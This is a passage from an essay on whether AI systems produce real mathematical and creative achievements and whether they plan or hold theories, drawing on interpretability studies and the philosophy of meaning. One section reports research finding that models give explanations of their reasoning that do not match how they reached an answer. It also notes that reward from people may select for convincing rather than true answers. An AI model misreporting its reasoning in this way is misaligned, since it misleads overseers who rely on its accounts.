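| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model also made 172 attempts at most of the other problems, and all of them failed. The whole exercise cost more than $220,000.

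These results are better evidence of achievement than successes selected by a company, because Epoch AI also reported the failures. Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August 2026, so the model cannot have copied one from its training text. It solved problem 74 every time and made no progress on most of the others, whereas we would expect occasional luck to produce scattered successes. Training seems to have left the model in a condition that suits certain problems. An account based on selection alone could not explain such a condition in humans either.

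By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's seven hundred manuscripts

In May, OpenAI claimed to have disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August with ten more claimed results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Mathematicians often build on each other's ideas, and a proof can combine known ideas in a new way, but this means that the two results were closer to what the model had read than OpenAI had suggested.

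On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, uses in three hours of thinking.

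Errors turned up within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a wrong plus or minus sign and the other two relied on it. The company also revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of them had a proof checked in Lean.

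By late November, Lean versions existed for about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

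Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or that it matters. Someone also has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Formal proofs can also be too long for anyone to read. The disproof that OpenAI announced in May was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical English, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

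Readers disagree about how much they can learn from the manuscripts. One mathematician called some of them AI slop, while another found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work rather well. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A valid proof that nobody understands is still a result, but it is less valuable to mathematicians, who often want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the method elsewhere.

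OpenAI has not named the model or published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance people gave it. They can only presume that its training resembled that of other language models. OpenAI had also faced a dispute over an earlier result. In September it announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on it alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

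Some achievements remain even if we set aside every unchecked manuscript and disputed result. The matrix method is new, useful and easy to verify. The five proofs and disproofs in Epoch AI's test are correct, unless Lean has a fault or someone misstated a problem, and they answer questions that an expert chose for their importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had concluded before these tests that AI systems could make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. I don't think one can reasonably deny that, in research mathematics, AI systems produce achievements as this report defines them.

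### Poems and music

The evidence is weaker for composition, because a computer can't check whether a sonnet is good, so researchers have to ask people to judge it. Runco cites several studies that credit machines with original and effective work on the basis of such judgments. In one 2023 study, Hitsuwari and colleagues asked people to rate the beauty of haiku by poets and by an AI system. The readers couldn't reliably tell which were which. The highest ratings went to machine haiku that a person had picked from a larger set, so the best results combined machine variation with human selection.

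Another study that Runco cites, by Koivisto and Grassini, compared how well chatbots and people invent unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, but the best people matched them. Both studies are three years old, and today's systems write much better than the ones tested. The studies also deal with very small pieces of work. A haiku has seventeen syllables, while the complaint against behaviourism was about symphonies, whose parts have to fit together across forty minutes.

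A high rating is also a little suspect as evidence of a poem's value. Developers commonly train chat systems to give answers that people prefer, so we should expect their poems to please people on a first reading. Such ratings don't measure whether readers would keep returning to a poem for a century.

Bozenhard's Oxford thesis, *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, mentions programs that compose in the style of Bach. Every bar of such a piece can be new while nearly everything good about it comes from Bach. Harmony students write chorales like this as exercises, and a good one shows skill, but few people would call it an achievement on the scale of the *Goldberg Variations*. A critic of behaviourism can therefore still say that no machine has composed a great symphony, but a machine may yet do so, and most people haven't composed one either.

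### Does it matter how the work came about?

Runco doesn't deny that machines produce original and useful things, but he thinks people who call the machines creative look only at the product and ignore the process. He compares this to a teacher who gives top marks to a polished assignment without asking whether the student copied it or got it from a chatbot. A second student's rougher work may contain far more creativity if she found the problem and worked through it herself. He prefers the term "artificial creativity" for what machines do.

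In Runco's view, machines lack several things that go into human creativity. They have no inner experience and no self to express honestly. They also lack intentionality, by which he means making deliberate choices, not the property of being about something. They don't find their own problems, and they produce hypotheses only when someone prompts them.

This is partly a choice about words, and a sensible one. Nanay likewise separated originality in products from creativity in minds, and a teacher has good reason to care about the difference. But the distinction doesn't justify the complaint about symphonies. Runco says that submarines don't swim, because they move through the water without deciding anything. If someone had claimed, though, that nothing could cross the Atlantic under water without swimming, a submarine that made the crossing would refute him, whatever we called its movement.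 Similarly, the critics said that learned responses could never *yield* a proof or a theory. If they now add that a proof counts only when a mind found it by deliberate choice, their claim becomes true by definition and no longer gives us a reason to think that behaviourism leaves something out.

Bozenhard gives a reason not to rely too heavily on our present idea of who can be creative. The Greeks believed that the Muse spoke through Homer and would have found it odd to credit him with creating anything. The word "creativity" apparently dates only from 1875.

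Runco's point about finding problems is factual, and the evidence on it is unsettled. Erdős posed the problems in Epoch AI's test, Bloom selected them, and Epoch AI set the rules. For AlphaEvolve, outside mathematicians including Terence Tao suggested most of the problems and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what they wanted and which scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. When they scored the wrong thing, they had to notice and try again. This was a large part of the work, so it would be wrong to give the machine all the credit. People and AI systems increasingly share the work in ordinary research as well. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and 6 per cent credited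 it with a substantial part of the research.

But solving a problem is a separate achievement from setting it. A mathematician who proves one of Erdős's conjectures didn't come up with the problem either, and nobody thinks less of the proof for that. A scoring rule can rank 48 multiplications above 49 without giving any hint of how to get to 48, and people had known for 56 years that they were looking for a method with fewer than 49.

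The OpenAI manuscripts may include problems that the model itself posed. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, Runco would have to withdraw at least the claim that machines never find problems, though he could still say that somebody had asked the model to look for problems.

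Runco's other claims, about selves and deliberate choices, are harder to test. He himself says that output tells us little about the process behind it, and he is right. A correct proof of problem 126, for example, doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra chose its steps for a reason.

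## Evidence of planning and theory inside AI models

To find out whether an AI system consists only of learned responses, we have to look at how it works. Researchers can change a language model's internal states without retraining it, so they can run the intervention test that nobody could run on Newton.

### Finding a feature and changing it

A language model divides text into tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates a long list of numbers at each layer, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. Single numbers are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that track one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

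In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculations using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They labelled features by looking at passages of text that activate them. They then traced a word the model had produced back to the features that contributed to it.

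The tracing describes the imitation, so its result is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing the features in the original. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the tracing, "Dallas" appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down, although the researchers also found a more direct shortcut working alongside this step.

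### A rhyme before its line

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude, which writes one token at a time, to produce a rhyming line by starting with anything plausible and finding a rhyme only when it reached the last word. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, which activated the features for both words. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", through other features that are usually active just before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

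The researchers could also supply a word for the line to end on. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they injected a feature for "green" from a different poem, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot poem, they tried the same kind of change at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

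Someone who reads only the finished line, "like a starving rabbit", can't tell whether "rabbit" influenced the choice of "like" or just happened to fit after "like a starving". Reading a thousand more couplets wouldn't settle the question, since a good improviser might have written them all. The intervention shows that the "rabbit" state helped produce the line and wasn't just a separate effect of the same training.

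Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and can't say whether the model had no plan for the rest or had one that their features didn't capture. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

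A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), found similar planning with a different method. The researchers worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to calculate which pattern of internal activity tends to make the model produce that word, either next or later on. They could then see which words a given internal state made the model more likely to say.

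After the line "The soldier marched into the night", this method showed "fight" as the model began the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Since "morning" comes before the rhyme, the planned word had affected the choice of an earlier word.

### Models that rhyme without much planning

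Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. (Ameisen also worked on the carrot experiment.) An internal state must cause the model to write both a particular later word and the words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a state that is active at "Texas" may cause "Austin" later, but the model would have written "is" anyway, so by this standard it hasn't planned.

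Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, and found some planning over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter version, features for "accountant" were active at that point, and removing them made "an" less likely. The smallest versions always wrote "a".

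Couplets gave a different result. The same 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme for about 60 per cent of the first lines. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the model used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But it was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the second line it had originally written as from the altered one, so it apparently writes most of the line with little regard to how it will end. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending bring in the sound from the first line, and the model writes a rhyming word.

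Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the carrot experiment on four small open models and found no plan at the line break. When he injected a word there, the model used it as the first word of the new line, rather than as the rhyme, in 703 of 720 samples. He also replaced the entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. Jacopin doesn't consider this a refutation of the Claude result, because Claude is far larger and his way of finding features could overlook a plan. Replacing the whole state doesn't depend on finding features, so that test is good evidence about these small models.

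Evidence of planning seems to depend on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked at the line break for information about the coming rhyme in several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama-3, and found it clearly only in the largest model of each family.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, nevertheless concluded that all 23 open models they tested plan their rhymes, including some with only a billion parameters. They averaged the internal states for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the state at a single token at the end of the first line. This usually changed the rhyme. But the intervention worked consistently at the last word of the first line, which is where Hanna and Ameisen's models later get the sound. Changing the state there may be more like giving the model a different line to rhyme with than changing its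 plan.

A second test by Maar and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and let the models finish them. In every model, the new last word had the original rhyme more often than chance. The rest of the line had therefore made that rhyme more likely, as it would if the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to it. Part of the effect could come from the subject of the first line, though, since a line about the night may well lead to one about light.

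Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on prediction alone might produce so little planning. When a model learns to predict a text, the text supplies the correct next word even after the model has made a mistake, so the model never has to finish a line it began badly. A model trained with rewards for its own responses has to continue from the words it has already produced, so this training may encourage planning more. If this hypothesis is right, reinforcement, which Skinner used to explain behaviour without appealing to plans, is one cause of planning.

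### Predicting orbits without a law of gravitation

A theory has to do more than predict the cases it came from. Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's law also explained why it went there and applied to things other than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would move from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

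They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet would stay where it was.

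Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law:

*F* = *G* × *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

Here *F* is the gravitational force between two bodies, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on some correct forces and had it predict others. If it had already been using masses and distances to predict orbits, it should have learned this new task easily, but its predictions were poor.

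To find out what rule the network was following, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One of them was:

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*<sub>1</sub>))

Distance has no effect on gravity in this formula or in two of the others. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time. This shows that a system can pass the test, although the predictor started with quantities that the network had to infer.

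One of those quantities is impossible to work out from an ordinary orbit. The force on a planet equals its mass times its acceleration, so the planet's mass cancels:

*m*<sub>planet</sub> × *a* = *G* × *m*<sub>planet</sub> × *m*<sub>sun</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>, and therefore *a* = *G* × *m*<sub>sun</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

A planet a thousand times heavier than another can follow practically the same path. The force on it is a thousand times greater, so nobody could calculate the force from the path alone.

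But Vafa and colleagues had allowed for this. Before testing how well the network predicted the size of the force, they trained it further on data that included two correct forces from each test orbit. Within one orbit only the distance changes, so a force of 8 units at one distance must be 2 units at twice the distance, whatever the masses are. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably moves the other, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

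The problem also extended beyond forces. In a broader test, the researchers trained the network on a hundred small data sets, each depending in a simple way on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits that differed greatly in these quantities, and different predictions for orbits that were nearly the same.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions, with ten correct forces from each solar system, and asked it to fill in the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. These models can state Newton's law when asked, so they resembled Ryle's music student, who could recite the rules of counterpoint but not apply them. Current models may do better.

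*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) observes that the original study left unclear why the orbit network failed. Its subtitle points to inductive biases, a learner's tendencies to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. A 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues cite, also suggests that these biases matter. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network, which recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. Newton had more to go on than the positions of planets, including Galileo's work on falling bodies.

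The experiment therefore shows that nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee a theory, but it doesn't show that training can never produce one. The orbit network is much like the student who knew a rule for the length of a planet's year but not how gravity produced it.

### Othello boards

In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello had developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. A 2024 analysis questioned this interpretation, describing the network's method as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb with no single coherent picture of the board behind them.

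Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Each network's top-ranked move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained one network further to describe the whole board, it often produced boards that had pieces on the wrong squares but allowed the same moves as the real board. The networks seemed to distinguish mainly between positions that allowed different moves. This is close to what a behaviourist would expect, since the networks treated two situations alike if their training had called for the same responses to both.

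Other results in the same study are harder to explain this way. Vafa and colleagues tested whether one of the networks could tell which colour had more pieces on the board. It was right about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an otherwise identical network that had never learned to predict moves. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the first network something about the board that was useful beyond that task.

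### Whether a model's explanations are accurate

A model's explanations of how it reached an answer are unreliable, although asking for them is much easier than tracing its features. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had learned how people explain sums from its training text, and had learned separately how to do them.

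Longer written reasoning can be misleading too. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. According to Maar and colleagues, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues shows the same in newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. A reader of Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared such cases to the rhyming couplets, because the model settles on the ending first and then writes the steps that lead to it. A misleading explanation can therefore be evidence that the model planned ahead.

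Some of a model's reports about itself depend on the inner state they describe. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Their method detected "soccer" inside the model just before it answered, and when they replaced this with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

In another experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the representation that determined its answers about the language wasn't guiding its writing in that language.

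Gurnee and colleagues think that a small part of the model's activity supports its reports and its more flexible reasoning, while much routine work bypasses it. They compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything, so their findings don't support Blanshard's view that conscious ideas produce compositions and discoveries. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still being revised while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions. These outside experts therefore examined the work before it was finished, but they weren't entirely independent of it.

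In a long proof, unlike a short sum, each new line depends partly on the lines already written. An experimenter could change a line of the working and see whether the conclusion changed. But even if it did, the text might not show why the model had tried that approach. None of these experiments examined the models that solved Erdős's problems, so we don't know whether anything like a plan guided their proofs.

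### States that training produced

A behaviourist can reply that all of these features are effects of training, and that Claude has a feature for "rabbit" only because of the text it learned from. That is true, but a state with a history can still be a cause, like the engine in Blanshard's analogy. In the rhyme experiment, the second line changed when the inner state changed, even though the history stayed the same.

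A behaviourist could reasonably object to the experiments on rats that the researchers' intervention was part of the animal's history. The same objection is weaker for the model, because injecting a feature leaves its weights unchanged and so teaches it nothing. If we count every change to an inner state as history, saying that history determines behaviour no longer excludes inner causes.

A better reply is that the features resemble what Skinner called silent verbal behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues identify a state by the word it disposes the model to say, which is almost how Skinner would have described a thought. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in conversations where nobody interrupted it. When they removed the states that this training had produced, most of the improvement disappeared.

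This fits Skinner's ideas that much of our thinking is silent talk and that teaching people what to say can change what they do. But it works only because the silent states affect behaviour, which Skinner denied when discussing Newton. Later behaviourists such as Moore can accept the result.

Behaviourists still have to explain why "rabbit" affected the words before it. Jacopin's small models produced an early verbal response without a plan, since the injected word came out immediately, at the start of the line instead of the end. In Claude, "rabbit" did not appear until the end of the line, and it helped select "like" along the way. We could call this a silent response that is held until its place in the line and shapes the responses leading up to it, but that describes a plan.

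The same inner state can also serve several purposes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's inner state for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. A separate learned response to each question wouldn't explain why one swap changed all the answers. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

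Claude's couplets are a clear case of planning, so current AI systems are not made only of learned responses, if that means responses with no plan behind them. But this isn't evidence of what produced any other achievement. The orbit network predicted planetary motion almost perfectly without a usable law of gravitation, and some small models rhyme with little sign of a plan. A cognitive scientist who thinks a plan or theory guided a machine's proof needs evidence from inside the model that wrote it.

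## Whether the states of AI systems are about anything

When researchers replaced a language model's internal state for "France" with its state for "China", its answers often changed to match. The state evidently guides the model's answers, but that doesn't make it about China, just as determining which doors a key opens doesn't make the key's notches about those doors.

Some things stand for others only because people use them that way. A blue line on a map is about a river because mapmakers and their readers use blue lines for rivers. If they agreed to use blue lines for roads, the same line would be about a road. A traveller's belief that the river lies to the north seems different, because it is about the river whether or not anyone interprets the belief. Philosophers say that the line has derived intentionality and the belief has original intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023),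 in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the same contrast using the terms extrinsic and intrinsic meaning.

A language model's words could be about things even if its inner states are not. A printing press can print the sentence "Mars is cold", which is about Mars even though nothing inside the press is. Some of the arguments below concern only the words, so even if they succeed, nothing follows about the states.

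### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never by itself give a machine original intentionality. He was thinking of programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger that arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a good program will answer that he didn't.

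Searle imagined doing such a program's work by hand, in Chinese, which he couldn't read. He sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People pass him stories and questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A program tells a computer how to handle symbols by their shape, without using their meaning.
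2. A man who knows no Chinese could carry out such a program by hand, and his answers could be as good as a native speaker's.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the machine, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". But Searle's answer assumes that the man would share any understanding his rule-following produced. If someone asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but the rules would have him say yes to the same question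 in Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that the English answer, which Searle trusts, is evidence only about the man.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving arms, so that real hamburgers cause some of its symbols. Searle answered that this concedes his main point, since it adds connections with the world to the program, and that answer is fair. He also imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the characters now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are still only shapes. This second answer has the same weakness as before, because the robot might have states about hamburgers even if the man doesn't.

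The argument, then, shows at most that a machine needs something besides a program. Searle agreed that some machines can think, because he considered the brain a machine. He believed that brains have causal powers that programs lack, and left it to biologists to identify those powers.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could be about anything, whether or not the machine understood them. He imagined someone who knew no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models face a similar problem, because the models turn words into lists of numbers and may learn only from text.

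These lists capture many relations between words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) describes an early system in which the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". But a dictionary also records how kings are related to queens, and Harnad's learner still couldn't connect either word with a person.

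### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, conclude from this kind of problem that everything language models write is strictly meaningless. They argue that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is the sporting kind. Her listeners take her to mean the sporting kind, which would make her statement true. Yet most of us would say that she made a mistake, so her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages.

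Sita has a concept of each kind of bat, and she intends the animal if her thought about the animal leads her to say the word, even if she never consciously resolves to mean it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that a language model can't have even this modest intention. The model divides text into pieces chosen for efficiency rather than meaning, and gives "bat" the same code in both senses. It learns only to predict these pieces. The same kind of network can also learn from protein structures or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its numbers as representing words.

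The point about "bat" holds only for the model's first step. As Grindrod explains, each layer then revises the numbers for a word based on the words around it, so "bank" can have different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about money. Claude's plan to use "rabbit" in its couplet also looks rather like an intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, since it was an inner state that led to a word.

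They could reply that this state was about the word and not the animal. But then they would need to explain what makes any state about an animal. They can't appeal to intentions, because an intention to talk about rabbits is already about rabbits. They explain how words get their meaning from minds, but they assume the original intentionality of minds.

If chatbots write nothing meaningful, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply what they call ersatz meaning. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the sense most likely to teach them something. They would do the same if an ant's trail in the sand spelled a sentence. By contrast, a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* preserves the words Carson chose and what she meant by them.

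The comparison with the ant goes too far. An ant that spelled one true sentence would be very unlikely to spell another, whereas a model can go on writing them for hours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute this to statistics and deny that meaning has any influence. They imagine people who speak English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and argue that training on the same strings of text would produce the same model. But speakers of English* would be very unlikely to write the same text. If "rain" meant fire, nobody would write that rain fills rivers, unless many other words had changed their meanings to match. The statistics of a text therefore depend partly on what its words mean, though they don't fully determine those meanings.

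### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word can refer to something its user knows almost nothing about. Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He repeats this in a text message to a friend. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, but Luke has still said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel.

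Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in explaining what a word refers to by its history. Luke got "Peano" from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" to refer to elms, because other speakers know the difference. A language model gets its words from text with this kind of history, so its word "elm" may refer to elms even though the model has had no contact with them.

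Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model can refer to things depends on whether it belongs to our linguistic community, though they don't claim to have settled the matter. To make membership seem possible, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to hold conversations. Most people would probably accept that he can refer to Peano, although he is as isolated as a language model.

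Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that intentions are still necessary, quoting Kripke in support. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had allowed that some such intention may be necessary, but thought it must be very slight, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community. They left open whether models have it.

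A further difficulty is that Luke could already think about people before he heard of Peano. The history of the name explains why his message is about Peano and not Gödel, but not how he can think about anything at all. We readily assume that Izzy can think too, because he has a human brain. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss whether a model's words refer, but set aside whether the model itself does. Even if they are right, a model's word "Peano" may be about Peano only in the way that a printed word is.

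Grindrod applies to language models the British philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers have met the person or thing named and can add to what others know about it, while consumers depend on producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and on Grindrod's account a language model is a consumer of every name it uses.

### Meaning from selection

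A theory of original intentionality has to explain how a state can be wrong. A speck of dirt can make a frog shoot out its tongue just as a fly does. If the frog's inner state were about whatever caused it, that state could never be wrong. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explains the mistake by natural selection. Frogs inherited the mechanism because it caught flies for their ancestors, so its function is to catch flies, and it fails when it responds to dirt.

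A heart has a function too, but it isn't about anything. Millikan adds that a representation performs its function by corresponding to how things are. A honeybee's dance, for example, sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is.

Skinner used selection by consequences to replace purpose in explanations of behaviour. Millikan uses the same kind of selection history to explain what a purpose is, and then how a state can be about something. If she is right, a history of reinforcement can give an animal or a machine representations, so that history is no reason to deny that it has them.

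Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models already meet this sort of condition. As Grindrod summarises their argument, a state needs a causal link to what it is about, and the system needs a function that involves the world. Text can supply the link, as it does between us and Aristotle. Human feedback can supply the function, though learning to predict text may not. If people reward a model for true answers, training selects inner states that help its answers match the facts.

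Grindrod rejects this argument. He points out that a network could learn to predict a complicated artificial language in which no word meant anything, so learning to predict text doesn't by itself give a network a function concerning the world. He also finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should give a model intentionality, when GPT-3 was already impressive without that stage.

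The second objection is weak, because how well a model performs and what its states are about are separate questions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that training on feedback changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter afterwards. Developers also rely on reward much more than they did when Grindrod was writing. A more serious problem is that people reward answers they believe. Training may therefore have selected some states because they help convince people, whether or not the answers are true. This is less of a problem in mathematics when a program checks each proof.

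Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to a model's words. People keep saying "It's raining" because it often gives listeners true beliefs about rain, which is useful to both speakers and listeners. Giving listeners those beliefs is the sentence's function, and a new use of the sentence has that function if the function helps to explain why someone or something produced it. This isn't true of an ant's trail, or of the output of a simple program that always picks the most common next word. Grindrod thinks it is true of a language model's output, because training has made the model sensitive to the reasons people use words. On his view, a model's sentence "It's raining" is about rain, even though the model has no mental states about rain.

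Many philosophers find it hard to accept that meaning depends so heavily on history. Suppose a fault filled a disk with random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. The accidental copy would write the same proofs as the original, and the experiment with "France" and "China" would give the same results. But on this view none of the copy's inner states would be about anything, because nothing selected them. Millikan accepts consequences of this kind. They are awkward for a cognitive scientist, because the states explain the copy's behaviour as well as they explain the original's.

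### Beliefs as a way to predict

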